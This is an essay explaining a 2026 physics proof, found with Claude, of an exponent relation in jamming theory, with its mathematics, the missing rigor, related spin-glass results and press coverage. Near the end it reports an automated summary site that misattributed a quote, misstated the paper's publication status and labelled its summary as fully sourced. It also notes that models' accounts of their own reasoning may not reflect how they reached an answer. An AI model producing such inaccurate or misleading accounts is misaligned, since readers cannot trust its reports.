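We can see why the power is c from the full density P(y, h), which includes the contacts and the ordinary gaps. Let F be the scaled curvature of the penalty at every gap h, so that F becomes f inside the strip. The equations for P and for the penalty run through the levels in opposite directions, so their drift terms cancel when we multiply P by a function of F and integrate over all gaps.

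Earlier calculations had used this cancellation. Franz and colleagues multiplied the perceptron's density by the slope of its penalty and integrated. Drift and diffusion dropped out, so the integral was the same at every level, and they could calculate the pressure from the smallest clusters. In 2014, Charbonneau and colleagues obtained D = 2N by tracking the integral of P·F² from level to level, which amounts to choosing G = f². Their integral includes the whole peak of contacts, which has a finite area, so it avoids the infinite integral that f² gives in the strip equation.

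Three facts about the full density are enough to recover the result:

- Marginal stability keeps the integral of P·F² the same at every level.
- The integral of P·F changes with y at the rate −(c/y) times the integral of P·F·(1 − F). This is the general calculation with G = f, for which G″ is zero and diffusion contributes nothing.
- The integral of P·F is the sum of the integrals of P·F² and P·F·(1 − F).

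Let E(y) be the integral of P·F·(1 − F), the number of undecided pairs. The integral of P·F² is constant, so E changes by the same amount as the integral of P·F. The rate of change of E is therefore −(c/y)·E, so E follows the power law E ~ y^(−c). The strip gives E ~ y^(a−b). If E is not zero, the two exponents must be equal, so b − a = c.

Without marginal stability, the integral of P·F² would change too, and the undecided pairs would disappear at a different rate. The central identity gives the difference. Dividing it by K and rearranging, we get

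b − a = c + c·(D − 2N)/K.

The extra term compares diffusion, which contributes D, with the growth term in the equation for f, which contributes 2N. At c = 0.5, where a + b is above 1, the extra term is negative, and the undecided pairs disappear more slowly than y^(−c).

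## Ruling out the case in which the identity says nothing

Marginal stability reduces the central identity to (1 − a − b)·K = 0. If K is zero, any value of a + b satisfies this equation, so the proof requires K to be nonzero.

K is the integral of p₁·f·(1 − f) over all t. Suppose that p₁ is positive everywhere and f lies between 0 and 1. Then the integrand is never negative. Since f is continuous and goes from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right, it is strictly between 0 and 1 on some interval. The integrand is positive there, so K is positive.

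If f went below 0 or above 1, positive and negative contributions to the integral could cancel. The product f·(1 − f) is 0.25 where f is 0.5, but −0.24 where f is −0.2 or 1.2. K might still be nonzero, but we would have to calculate the integral to rule out zero. In the numerical solution f stays between 0 and 1, but Parisi and Zamponi still needed a proof.

### Why p₁ is never zero

The function p₁ cannot be negative because it comes from a density of pairs of spheres, but it could be zero in places. An isolated zero would not make K vanish, but K would vanish if p₁ were zero throughout the region where f lies strictly between 0 and 1.

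Suppose p₁ is zero at some point t*. Its slope must be zero there too, since otherwise p₁ would be negative on one side of t*. The equation for p₁ is linear and contains no derivative higher than the second, so the value and slope at a single point determine the whole solution. Since both are zero at t*, p₁ would be zero everywhere. But p₁ must follow a positive power law on each side, so t* cannot exist.

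Two terms in the equation jump at t = 0, so the argument has to be checked there. As t increases through zero, −cH·p₁ rises by c·p₁. J″ rises by 2/c, so −(c²/2)·p₁·J″ falls by c·p₁. The two jumps cancel, so p₁″ is continuous and the argument also holds at t = 0.

### The highest and lowest points of f

The equation for f is (c/2)·f″ + v·f′ + c·f·(1 − f) = 0, where the drift v contains the unknown function J′. At a highest or lowest point the slope f′ is zero, so the term with v disappears. After dividing by c/2, we have

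f″ = −2·f·(1 − f).

Suppose f rises above 1 somewhere. It tends to 1 on the far left and 0 on the far right, so it must reach its greatest value at some finite t. If that value is 1.1, then f″ = −2 × 1.1 × (−0.1) = 0.22 there. A positive second derivative means the curve bends upwards, which is impossible at a highest point. The same contradiction follows for any value above 1, so f never exceeds 1.

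Now suppose f falls below 0 and its lowest value is −0.1. Then f″ = −2 × (−0.1) × 1.1, which is again 0.22. This time there is no contradiction, because a curve should bend upwards at its lowest point.

A mechanical picture helps explain the difference. If we read t as time and f as the position of a particle, the term −c·f·(1 − f) acts as a force that is zero at 0 and at 1. Near 1 it pushes the particle away, and near 0 it pulls it back, so 1 is the top of a hill and 0 is the bottom of a valley. The particle starts on the hilltop and comes to rest in the valley. f cannot exceed 1, because a particle that rolled down the far side of the hill would never return. But a particle rolling into the valley can overshoot the bottom, to positions below 0, if there is too little friction. The friction comes from the term v·f′, which disappears when we look only at a lowest point of f.

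### How many solutions the equation for J has

Parisi and Zamponi give a stronger reason for the failure. They state that the equation for J has a discrete family of solutions J₀, J₁, J₂, …, which differ in how many times f crosses zero. In J₀, f stays between 0 and 1, while in all the others it is negative over some interval. If this were true, nobody could derive the lower limit from the equation for J alone, because the derivation would apply to every member of the family. One would have to select J₀ on other grounds.

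Parisi, Zamponi and Claude do not prove that the other solutions exist. Charbonneau and colleagues reported in 2014 that the shooting method gives a unique solution for each value of c. A short calculation, which is not in the 2026 paper, shows that this is correct.

The calculation applies the reasoning about highest and lowest points to Franz and colleagues' function M = t·H + (c/2)·J′, whose slope is f. Far to the left M is close to t, so it is negative and rising. Far to the right it tends to zero. Differentiating the equation for J once and using b = (1 + c)/2 gives

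(c/2)·M″ + (b·t − c·M)·M′ = (b − c)·M.

At a turning point of M, the slope M′ is zero and the equation reduces to (c/2)·M″ = (b − c)·M. Since c is below 1, b is larger than c, so M″ has the same sign as M. A turning point must therefore be a minimum where M is positive and a maximum where M is negative. There can be no turning point where M is zero, because a solution whose value and slope are both zero at one point is zero everywhere.

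If f were negative over some interval, M would fall there. M rises on the far left, so the fall would have to begin at a maximum, and that maximum would lie below zero. After falling further, M would have to turn upwards at a minimum, also below zero, to reach its final value of zero. But turning points below zero can only be maxima, so M never falls and f is never negative.

The same method shows that there is only one solution. Let w be the difference between two solutions M₁ and M₂, and let f₂ be the slope of M₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives, at any turning point of w,

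(c/2)·w″ = (b − c + c·f₂)·w.

The bracket is positive because f₂ is never negative, so w cannot have a maximum above zero or a minimum below zero. Since w tends to zero at both ends, it must be zero everywhere. The two solutions then have the same J′, and because J tends to zero on the right in both, they have the same J.

The extra solutions J₁, J₂ and so on therefore do not exist for any c between 0 and 1. Their absence makes the proof of a + b = 1 easier, because the lower limit for f follows from the equation for J after all.

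### The published route through the Fisher–KPP equation

To select one solution from the supposed family, Parisi and Zamponi return to the flow equation of the 2014 theory. They replace f with a function of two variables, F(y, h), which is the scaled curvature of the overlap penalty at cluster level y and gap h. For large y, F becomes f inside the strip around zero gap.

As the flow moves from the smallest clusters to larger ones, y decreases and F changes according to

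−∂F/∂y = S·F″ + V·F′ + (c/y)·F·(1 − F).

The primes are derivatives with respect to h, S is positive and depends only on y, and V is a drift. The factor c/y applies at large y, and a different positive factor replaces it at other levels. Parisi and Zamponi derive the equation by differentiating the flow of the penalty twice with respect to h. The product F·(1 − F) appears, as f·(1 − f) did earlier, because H² equals H. If F keeps a fixed shape while its width shrinks as y^(−b), this equation reduces to the equation for f.

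Equations of this type combine random spread with logistic growth, which is slow near 0, fastest at 1/2 and zero at 1. In the equation for F, the first term on the right describes the spread and the last describes the growth. With growth alone, the ratio F/(1 − F) would increase by a factor of about 2.6 each time y fell by a factor of ten.

Mathematicians call this the Fisher–KPP equation. *The Wave of Advance of Advantageous Genes* (Fisher, 1937) and *Studies of the Diffusion with the Increasing Quantity of the Substance* (Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov, 1937) introduced it independently. Both papers are about a gene that slightly improves survival in a species whose members wander at random. The wandering spreads the gene, and selection makes it more common until nearly every animal carries it. If an animal typically moves one unit of distance per generation and the gene raises the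 chance of survival by one part in 10,000, the gene advances by 0.01 units per generation. The zone in which it is neither rare nor common is about 100 units wide.

Kolmogorov and Piskunov also studied the case in which the concentration starts at exactly 0 on one side of a line and exactly 1 on the other. The concentration stays between 0 and 1 at all later times. F starts the same way, because for the smallest clusters it is 0 for gaps and 1 for overlaps.

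The gene equation also shows why the starting condition can matter. After a long time, its solution becomes a wave that moves at a constant speed without changing shape. Simpson and McCue (2024), in *Fisher-KPP-type models of biological invasion*, explain how to look for such waves by solving an equation for their shape alone. In suitable units, for positive speeds below 2, that equation has solutions that oscillate around zero and are negative over infinitely many intervals. The full equation never produces them from a population that starts with no negative densities. The shape equation therefore has unphysical solutions, as Parisi and Zamponi supposed the equation for J does. However, the friction in the shape equation is constant, while the friction in the equation for f changes with t and depends on f itself.

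### The first touching point

To show that F stays between 0 and 1, one follows the flow from its start and looks for the first place where F could leave this range.

Suppose F has never been negative and now reaches 0 at some gap. F has a minimum there, so F′ = 0 and F″ ≥ 0. The growth term is zero because F is zero. The right-hand side of the flow equation is therefore zero or positive, so F is not falling at that gap.

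If F instead reaches 1 at some gap, it has a maximum there, so F′ is again zero and F″ is zero or negative. The growth term is also zero because 1 − F is zero, so F is not rising. Arguments that use the signs of derivatives at a maximum or minimum are called maximum principles.

The lower limit works here because the flow has a beginning. With f alone, we had to start from an existing dip. Below zero, the growth term is negative and deepens the dip while spread fills it in, so the two effects could in principle balance. In the flow, we look at the moment before any dip exists, when F is exactly 0 and there is no growth term to create one.

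Parisi and Zamponi label this argument a sketch. Showing that F is not falling at 0 is slightly too weak, because a quantity can pass through zero while its rate of change is zero, as −s³ does at s = 0. The standard remedy is to add a tiny term that grows steadily along the flow, which makes the inequality strict, and then let that term shrink to zero. A full proof also requires checking that F keeps its limits of 1 at very negative h and 0 at very positive h. Parisi and Zamponi name both steps and refer to textbooks for them. They derive the equation for F only on either side of h = 0, but do not separately discuss a touching point at h = 0 itself.

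These gaps are technical, and the result agrees with the numerical solution. The paper also assumes that F approaches f in the strip as y grows, which is needed to carry the limits over from F to f. The argument with M needs neither the sketch nor this assumption, because it uses only the equation for J and J's behaviour at the two ends. The paper fully proves the other two bounds, that p₁ is positive (given that it is a density) and that f does not exceed 1.

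With these bounds, K is positive and a + b = 1. The argument does not cover a p₁ that changes sign, because positive and negative contributions to K could then cancel. In the unpublished check where p₁ changes sign once, a + b was still 1, which would be a strange coincidence if K were zero there. Parisi and Zamponi think K is probably nonzero for all such solutions, but they prove it only for the positive solution.

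## What the proof establishes and what it assumes

Parisi and Zamponi's final theorem states that a + c/2 = 1/2 at the value of c for which D = 2N. This is the same as a + b = 1, since b = (1 + c)/2. The theorem also assumes that J belongs to the "physical branch", on which f stays between 0 and 1, but this condition excludes nothing because the equation for J has only one solution.

The theorem is about two differential equations. If c lies between 0 and 1, J solves its equation with the limits 1 and 0, p₁ is a positive solution with the required power law on each side, and D = 2N, then a + b = 1. Checking this requires no knowledge of sphere packings. Applying the theorem to packings also requires that these equations describe them, an assumption the proof takes from the 2014 theory.

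The theorem does not give the value of c. With a + b = 1, c alone determines all three measurable exponents:

α = (1 − c)/(1 + c), θ = (3c − 1)/(1 − c), κ = 1 + c.

Since θ must be positive, c must exceed 1/3, so α is less than 1/2 and κ is greater than 4/3. Finding c = 0.41574 within the remaining range still takes a numerical solution, and no formula for it is known. The central identity simplifies the search. K is positive, so D equals 2N exactly when a + b = 1. One can therefore put a = (1 − c)/2 into the equation for p₁ and look for the c at which a positive solution has the right power laws on both sides, without calculating D or N.

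The theorem also applies only in infinitely many dimensions. In two and three dimensions, the evidence for the same exponents comes from simulations, such as those where Charbonneau and colleagues separated out the bucklers.

### Agreement of exponents, in one direction

Parisi and Zamponi conclude that phase-space and mechanical marginal stability are equivalent in the infinite-dimensional theory, and explain that the two "coincide at the level of critical exponents". They prove an implication, which assumes that the clusters within clusters form a continuous hierarchy. If they do, the replicon vanishes at every level, which gives D = 2N, then a + b = 1, and finally α = 1/(2 + θ) and κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ).

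Wyart needed a hypothesis about how packings form to turn the inequality α ≥ 1/(2 + θ) into an equality. In the infinite-dimensional theory, the equality now follows from the hierarchy, although the proof does not explain the avalanches behind Wyart's hypothesis.

A vanishing replicon is not enough by itself, as the random linear programming problem of Franz and Parisi shows. The implication needs the whole hierarchy of clusters.

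Parisi and Zamponi list the converse as an open problem, namely whether the fullRSB structure can be derived from mechanical marginal stability, at least in infinite dimensions. Part of the converse is easy if one accepts the equations for J and p₁ and leaves c free. The relation α = 1/(2 + θ) then implies a + b = 1, and the central identity gives D = 2N. But those equations already describe a system with infinitely many levels of clusters, so this argument assumes most of what a converse should prove.

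A proof of the converse would have to start from the forces and gaps in a packing and show that the possible arrangements split into clusters within clusters. The mechanical relations alone are probably not enough to show this. Wang and colleagues' plastic discs satisfied the relation between α and θ even as the exponents changed, whereas the fullRSB solution allows only one value for each exponent.

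### What the paper takes as given

The equations for J and p₁ describe the hierarchy of cluster distances, Δ(y), at large y. Parisi and Zamponi assume that Δ(y) exists and is unique. Charbonneau and colleagues calculated it numerically at a single density and checked that adding more levels no longer changed the curve. This is good evidence, but it does not rule out a second solution, or a jump or short flat stretch in the exact Δ(y). A flat stretch at large y would matter because the derivation of D = 2N requires Δ to have a nonzero slope.

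The proof also assumes the form of the solution at large y, including a power law for Δ(y) and a single strip between contacts and ordinary gaps. Charbonneau and colleagues wrote that they began with "some conjectures", based partly on numerical results and partly on "physical intuition". They inserted this form into the equations and found that the terms balanced. In a full numerical solution up to y = 10,000, the curves approached the predicted shapes. The calculation shows that a solution of this form is consistent, but not that the exact solution must have it.

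Parisi and Zamponi also take three results from 2014: b = (1 + c)/2, the vanishing replicon and D = 2N. If Δ(y) exists and decreases continuously, the vanishing replicon follows by differentiation, and the other two results follow given the assumed form at large y. A mathematician would still want a justification for some steps that physicists usually take for granted, such as letting y go to infinity inside an integral over all gaps.

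The published proof also assumes that F approaches f as y grows. Parisi and Zamponi write that they have not tried to prove this. Because of the argument with the function M, a + b = 1 does not depend on this assumption, but the connection with packings does, since the equation for J describes the spheres only if the flow approaches that shape.

The evidence that the equation for J has a solution at all, and that some c satisfies D = 2N, is numerical.

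### The replica method underneath

All these equations come from a replica calculation. Kurchan, Parisi and Zamponi (2012) began it in *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension. I* with a single level of clusters, but they already suspected that the exact answer at high pressure would need infinitely many levels.

Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, explains why such a calculation is not a proof. For a spin glass, physicists want the average of a logarithm, which is hard to calculate. They instead calculate the average of a power, which is easier when the exponent is a whole number because the power then describes that many copies of the system. They then treat the number of copies as a continuous variable and let it go to zero. But a formula derived for whole numbers of copies may not hold for fractions of a copy.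 The calculation also swaps this limit with the limit of a large system, which can change the answer.

The theory of spheres has the same difficulty, because the number of copies, m, goes to zero at jamming. A table of distances with no rows has no literal meaning, so the calculation uses formulas that still make sense in that limit.

In his interview with Physics World, Zamponi called the infinite-dimensional theory "mathematically rigorous", which is too strong if the word has its usual mathematical meaning. Parisi and Zamponi write in their paper that a fully rigorous construction would require extending the mathematics of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model to hard spheres, which is "beyond the scope of this note".

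### What mathematicians have proved for spin glasses

For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, Parisi's theory gives the free energy as the minimum of an expression over all probability distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The minimising distribution, called the Parisi measure, describes how similar two copies of the system are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Francesco Guerra proved that Parisi's value is a bound on the free energy, and Michel Talagrand proved in 2006, 27 years after Parisi's first paper on the method, that the bound is exact.

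Their work did not settle what the minimising distribution looks like. It could be concentrated on a few values, in which case the clusters have only a few levels, or it could cover a whole interval, as in fullRSB. By 2025, mathematicians knew that the number of values grows without limit as the temperature falls, but they could not rule out gaps between the values.

In July 2026, a month after the jamming preprint, Patrick Lopatto settled this question for the model without an external magnetic field in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*. The paper proves that at every temperature below the transition, the distribution covers an interval from 0 to some maximum q, with a smooth density below q and a positive weight at q.

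The proof uses a function Γ that the minimising distribution determines. Wherever the distribution has weight, Γ(s) must equal s and the slope of Γ can be at most 1. Suppose the distribution had a gap from 0.3 to 0.5. Since Γ(0.3) = 0.3 and Γ(0.5) = 0.5, the average slope across the gap would be exactly 1. Lopatto shows that inside a gap the slope can only fall and then rise, so it is largest at one of the ends, where it is at most 1. The slope is smaller in between, so the average must also be below 1, which is a contradiction.

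Once there are no gaps, Γ(s) = s on the whole interval, so the slope is 1 everywhere. The system is then only just stable at every level, which Lopatto describes as the rigorous form of marginal stability. Differentiating again gives an equation between two averages, much like the one that gives D = 2N in the theory of spheres. This proves the spin-glass versions of two 2014 results that Parisi and Zamponi take as given.

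Lopatto used large language models to suggest arguments, draft the text and write code for checks. *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (Lopatto, 2026) extends the result to a positive external field, where the interval starts above 0 and the measure gives positive weight to both of its ends.

Jamming resembles the spin glass at zero temperature, because the number m that goes to zero in the theory of spheres has the same role as temperature. *FRSB in the SK spin glass* (Hong-Bin Chen, 2026) proves that the hierarchy is continuous in the spin glass too, and that the maximum q approaches 1 as the temperature falls. In units where the transition is at temperature 1, the difference 1 − q lies between T² and 2T². The squared distance between two copies in the same smallest cluster is proportional to 1 − q, so it scales as T², and the spin-glass counterpart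 of κ is exactly 2.

Even in this simpler model, the limit near the smallest clusters is not fully proved. Chen proves that any sequence of temperatures falling to zero contains a subsequence along which the distribution at the upper end settles into one shape, but not that it does so along the whole sequence. The similar step from F to f for spheres is also unproved.

### Why hard spheres need more

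The proofs for spin glasses rely on the random interactions between magnetic atoms in the model. These interactions follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the energies of two arrangements depends only on how similar the arrangements are. Guerra and Talagrand used this to compare the model with simpler ones. Identical hard spheres have no random interactions, and their disorder comes from the positions they get stuck in. A jammed packing is also not an equilibrium state, so mathematicians would first need a precise definition of the glasses that the theory describes. They would then have to prove a formula for the entropy of these glasses before they could ask whether its solution is continuous, as Lopatto did for spin glasses, and then study its behaviour at jamming.

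The perceptron may be an easier route to the same exponents, because its training examples are random. Chen and Mourrat (2026), in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, report that other mathematicians recently obtained formulas for its free energy at every temperature and for any ratio of examples to weights. The formulas cover the spherical perceptron, in which the weights form a vector of fixed length. Chen and Mourrat prove a formula for a narrower class of models, using a different method that they expect to extend further.

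Such a formula corresponds to Talagrand's 2006 theorem, so it does not determine the structure of the solution. The jamming exponents appear only when the conditions are relaxed, which is called a negative margin. *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron* (2020) describes a region next to the jamming line where physicists predict fullRSB. Proving that prediction and then analyzing the solution close to the line would rigorously justify the equations for J and p₁ without involving any spheres.

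As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comment on the jamming proof, an extension of it or a computer-checked version. Zamponi told Physics World that he was applying the approach to packings made by placing spheres one at a time at random positions and never moving them. These packings fill up without jamming.

A computer check of the jamming theorem could be modeled on the one that accompanies Chen's paper, which ChatGPT 5.6 wrote from prompts and Chen verified. That check is written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, and it assumes seven results from analysis. A check of the jamming theorem would assume that J and p₁ exist and that D = 2N, and the computer would verify the bounds on f, the two cancellations and the integration by parts.

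## Why the authors had not found it

Parisi and Zamponi end their discussion by asking why they had not seen the proof themselves. Their answer begins with "Difficult to say". They had thought that a deep, direct relationship connected p₁ and J, and while looking for it they neglected a conceptually simple approach. They write that they had "not even tried" to integrate the equation for p₁ against a test function.

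The question is why experts who knew both equations well did not try a standard method for twelve years. Nobody had considered the method and dismissed it, though Lee's article could suggest this by describing the right approach as "too simple".

### The relation they were looking for

A direct relationship would be a formula that gives p₁ once J is known. It would have been valuable because it would have given the exponent a without an eigenvalue problem to solve.

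The behaviour of the two functions far from t = 0 makes a simple formula unlikely. Between t = 1 and t = 4, the power law for p₁ falls by less than half, while the leading factor in J falls by a factor of more than 100 billion. On the contact side, p₁ keeps growing, while J settles at 1 and its derivatives vanish. An ordinary combination of J and its derivatives would settle as quickly as they do, so a formula for p₁ would also have to contain t, or something like the logarithm of J. Such a formula is still possible, but nobody has found one and the proof does not need one.

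There is a close relationship between the two equations, however. Suppose we change J by a small amount δ(t) and ask which changes the equation for J allows. Keeping only terms proportional to δ gives

(c/2)·δ″ + v·δ′ = δ,

where v is the drift from the central identity. The equation for p₁ contains the combination (c/2)·p₁″ − (v·p₁)′. Mathematicians call this the transpose of the left-hand side above, which means that integration by parts turns one into the other. This is why v disappears when we integrate p₁ against a function of f. Parisi and Zamponi were therefore right to suspect a connection between p₁ and J, but it was in the equations rather than in the solutions, and they had already used it in 2014 to derive D = 2N.

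Parisi had described this way of thinking in a book he wrote with Piergiorgio Paterlini, excerpted on studiomatematica.it. He argues there that if a long calculation gives zero, either somebody constructed the exercise to give zero or there must be a shorter way to get it. A computer could do the algebra for a year and get the right result, and we would still not know why it was right.

The jamming identity is a zero of this kind, since it is equivalent to b − a − c = 0, and there was a shorter way to derive it. It is less clear whether the proof also gives the deeper reason Parisi wanted. The algebra alone explains little, although one can read it as a statement about how fast the undecided pairs of spheres disappear.

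### Expecting new physics

The agreement with Wyart's theory also gave the physicists a reason to look beyond the equations. Zamponi told Live Science that it suggested "entirely new physical concepts" were necessary to both link the two theories and explain a + b = 1.

This expectation combined two questions that turned out to be separable. The first is why a and b add up to 1, which had to follow from equations the physicists already had, without new physics. The second is why a calculation about copies of a glass should agree with an argument about pushing on a pile of balls. The proof leaves part of the second question open, and answering it may still require new concepts.

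Parisi and Zamponi's unpublished check with a p₁ that changes sign was also a clue in favour of plain algebra. The paper gives no date for the check, but if they made it years earlier, they did not follow it up.

The 2017 derivation may have discouraged the search for a proof from the equations at jamming alone. It obtained the relation by using the over-compressed side of jamming, which could easily have strengthened the impression that those equations were not enough. It also gave physicists a good reason to believe the relation, and so less reason to keep working on it.

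It is unclear how much work went into the problem. Zamponi told Physics World that the authors had spent years looking for something complicated, such as a "deeply hidden structural symmetry". According to InternetUA's *ШІ Claude допоміг фізикам розкрити просту таємницю складної теорії* (2026), the problem was central to the theory but so difficult that other work gradually took its place. Both accounts can be true, since the authors may not have worked on it steadily during the twelve years without a direct proof.

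### Cancellations that appear only at the end

The paper's remaining explanation is that the simple approach was "hard to see due to the many algebraic cancellations". One can check this by doing the calculation the most obvious way.

Someone who guessed the test function f·(1 − f) and wrote everything in terms of J would see no sign that the resulting expression would simplify. Since f contains J″, the second derivative of the test function contains the fourth derivative of J and the square of the third. The equation for p₁ adds the step function and terms multiplied by t.

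The paper is right that the result is invisible at the start, because the expression simplifies only after one derives the separate equation for f and substitutes it. But the calculation is short, and an expert could finish it in an afternoon. The cancellations made the method look unpromising, though they would not have stopped anyone who tried it. They matter mainly because people were looking for something deeper, and those who expect a hidden symmetry have little reason to try an unpromising integral.

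### Skills just outside the field

Zamponi told Live Science that a pure mathematician who works full time on such equations might well have spotted the solution. In his view, Claude gave the two physicists immediate access to mathematical training and formal skills "just outside our usual domain".

The remark about mathematicians is plausible. Those who study differential equations often have no formula for the solution and no physical picture to guide them, so multiplying by a test function is one of the first things they try. They would also have seen the equations for J and p₁ as a self-contained problem, without considering how it related to Wyart's packings.

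A lack of skill is a less convincing explanation. Undergraduates learn integration by parts, and physicists derive the virial theorem, which relates the average kinetic energy of a system to the forces in it, by multiplying an equation of motion by position and averaging. The 2014 and 2017 papers contain integrals of the same general type. The physicists seem not to have been in the habit of trying test functions on the strip equations, and their attention was elsewhere at the time.

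A mathematician would also have had to know about the problem. The conjecture appeared in long physics papers about replicas and hard spheres, where few specialists in differential equations would come across it. Parisi gave Claude the question in a conversation that already contained the equations.

### Claude's account of its own method

Claude gives its own explanation in the deposited transcript: it worked backwards from the desired conclusion.

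The structure of the proof fits this well. The goal is to derive b − a − c = 0 from the known fact D − 2N = 0, which requires an equation connecting the two. The exponent a appears only in the equation for p₁, and the integrals D and N each contain p₁ once, which suggests multiplying that equation by something and integrating. D also contains (f′)², and differentiating a function of f twice always produces (f′)². The multiplier should therefore be a function of f, and there is almost no choice about which function to use.

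But trial and error would also produce the same proof. Somebody who tried 1, f, f² and f·(1 − f) in turn would succeed on the fourth attempt. Claude might also have adapted a similar argument from its training data. A reader who had only the finished proof could reconstruct the backwards reasoning just as easily as Claude could, so the fact that the explanation makes sense is weak evidence of how Claude found the proof.

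Models' accounts of their own reasoning generally have this weakness. A language model generates the explanation as new text from the conversation so far, and that text may not describe the computation that produced the earlier answer. People also tidy up the story of their discoveries afterwards, but a mathematician may have dated notes and failed attempts to check it against.

A model's visible record can be incomplete too. Anthropic published an annotated record of a different mathematical project by Claude. According to its notes, which Claude wrote afterwards from the exported messages, the export leaves out the model's private reasoning and preserves only the length of each silent interval. Stronger evidence about the jamming proof would have to come from intermediate work, such as discarded test functions, or from repeating the request many times to see which routes the model takes.

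### What made the problem suitable

One can work backwards only from a known result. Parisi's request contained the exact statement to prove. Claude therefore did not have to do what is most of the work in many research problems, which is deciding what is worth proving and whether it is true.

The known numerical answer also made it possible to test a proposed identity before trying to prove it, using a program that solves for J and p₁. At c = 0.5, for example, a + b is above 1 and D/N is below 2, so neither side of the central identity is zero, and a wrong sign or a missing factor of 2 would show up at once. The paper does not say whether Claude used its program this way.

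The proof is also short, which leaves little room for an early mistake to spread. In *Vibe physics*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes a much longer job, in which he used only text prompts to guide a slightly older model, Claude Opus 4.5, through a calculation in high-energy physics. This took two weeks instead of the usual year, but more than 110 drafts. The comparison is rough, because Schwartz was producing a whole paper with extensive computation, but it shows how much supervision a longer calculation can require.

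Finally, the tools were standard. Test functions, integration by parts and equations with the growth term f·(1 − f) are all common in mathematics, and the new step was to combine them here. Bucci argues that language models do well on new problems that are structurally close to families of problems in the existing literature, where they can produce plausible moves that nobody has tried in that setting, such as a choice of test function. The jamming proof closely fits this description.

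A simple answer can be hard to find. The Conversation's *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* discusses a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when one polynomial map can be undone by another. That counterexample is also very simple, but finding it apparently meant searching an enormous number of possible maps. For jamming, the set of useful test functions is tiny. The hard part was deciding to look there at all, and a fresh reader, human or machine, can quickly get past that kind of difficulty.

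### One success and an unknown number of attempts

The case shows that a model found a useful idea that two leading specialists had missed in equations they had helped to derive, and that the proof was not intrinsically hard.

This proof does not show how often AI models solve such problems. *Due fisici e un'intelligenza artificiale hanno risolto un problema matematico decennale* (Avico, 2026) reports that Parisi and Zamponi returned to the problem as an ideal test for new AI models, so they chose it partly because it looked suitable. Other researchers have presumably put their own old conjectures to Claude and similar models, and those who got nothing useful rarely write a paper about it. The published record of this case would be the same whether one request in two succeeded or one in 200.

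Further successes do not remove this problem. *AI's solution of Conjecture 9.1* (Park and Talagrand, September 2026) presents a proof by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of a conjecture by Talagrand, who had proved Parisi's spin-glass formula. Park and Talagrand call the proof "very beautiful" and claim no credit for it. As with jamming, an expert had already stated precisely what to prove. Talagrand had made several conjectures in the same earlier paper, and we cannot infer from a proof of one how a model would do on the rest.

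Zamponi's current work on spheres placed one at a time is a useful contrast to the proof because it is unfinished. He told Live Science that AI greatly speeds up writing and optimising code for this problem, but that the "vast majority of the conceptual ideas" have had to come from him.

One could test how reliably Opus 4.7 finds a valid proof by giving it the jamming equations in many fresh conversations, some with the numerical work first and some without, and counting the successes. The model would need to have no internet access. Newer models would be poor substitutes because their training data may include the published answer.

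## Publication and press coverage, June to August 2026

Parisi and Zamponi posted their proof as a preprint on 2 June 2026. On 8 June Bucci discussed it in Il Foglio, working directly from the preprint, and the first reports appeared in China. On 12 June an Italian science podcast from Il Post covered it in the episode *Le AI stanno cambiando la matematica* (2026). The episode's description calls the identity one of the most long-standing problems in mathematics, so some of the exaggeration predates the press release.

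The peer-reviewed Journal of Statistical Mechanics: Theory and Experiment published the article on 1 July 2026, as number 073301 in issue 7. The journal had also published the 2014 solution. The preprint, which has the same title as the article, already cited the archived conversation, so reporters could have read the exchange with Claude from the beginning.

IOP Publishing, which belongs to the British Institute of Physics, publishes the journal jointly with SISSA Medialab, the publishing company of a research school in Trieste. SISSA Medialab also handles the journal's publicity, and its press release apparently had the headline "Nobel Prize-winning physicist uses Claude AI to solve decade-old physics math puzzle".

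Most of the coverage came in the following week. On 1 July the Taiwanese site TechNews published *諾貝爾獎得主 × Claude，破解困擾物理學界 12 年的數學猜想* (2026), and the newspaper La Repubblica published an interview with Parisi. By 2 July the American technology site Gizmodo had published Lee's article, and the science news site Phys.org had published a report. Avico's piece appeared in Blitz Quotidiano on 5 July. Live Science published its article on 16 July, and Physics World published the last of the longer accounts on 7 August.

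SISSA Medialab's list of press coverage has titles in English, Italian, Spanish, Chinese, Indonesian and Kinyarwanda. Reports also appeared in Ukrainian and Lithuanian.

### One text behind many reports

Several of the July reports describe jamming in similar words that are not in the preprint, where Parisi and Zamponi describe it as a transition at the density above which mechanical rigidity sets in. Avico describes a sort of traffic jam of particles, in which a fluid system such as foam or sand suddenly becomes solid while remaining disordered. *Un Nobel italiano e Claude risolvono un enigma di fisica rimasto aperto*, Libero 24x7's listing of a story from the Italian site Everyeye, has almost the same sentence, including the foam and sand. TechNews also defines jamming as a sudden change from fluid to rigid.

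The press release is the most likely common source of the reports. The sentence about several rounds of verification and revision, which Lee attributes to a press statement, also appears in Italian in Avico's article, without that attribution. Both articles also use Zamponi's remark that Claude's first idea was essentially correct. Because the reports may all be repeating one document, their agreement on a detail is weak evidence that it is right.

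Other outlets retold second-hand reports. InternetUA's *ШІ допоміг закрити наукову суперечку, що тривала понад 10 років* (2026), published on 6 July, relays an article by the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which relays Gizmodo. It describes the proof as ending a ten-year scientific dispute, although nobody had disputed that a + b = 1. Its link to the new paper leads to the 2014 paper instead.

The education site Orizzonte Scuola summarised La Repubblica's interview on 2 July, and Zazoom's *Giorgio Parisi risolve un rompicapo fisico decennale con l’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reposted the opening of that summary the same day.

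Pulse, a site that automatically writes summaries from other outlets' headlines, reported that physicists, "including Dr. Brown", had described the result as essentially correct. It had combined two headlines. One, from the Canadian local paper Niagara Now, began with "Dr. Brown:" and continued that AI had solved a problem that "stumped us for decades". In the other, Lee's, physicists call Claude's solution "essentially correct". Neither headline supports attributing that view to Brown. The summary also said that the proof would now go through peer review, although the journal had already published it, and carried a label stating that its sources supported every claim.

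Even Lee's headline is easy to misread. The physicists who call the solution essentially correct are its authors, and Zamponi was describing Claude's first idea, not the finished proof.

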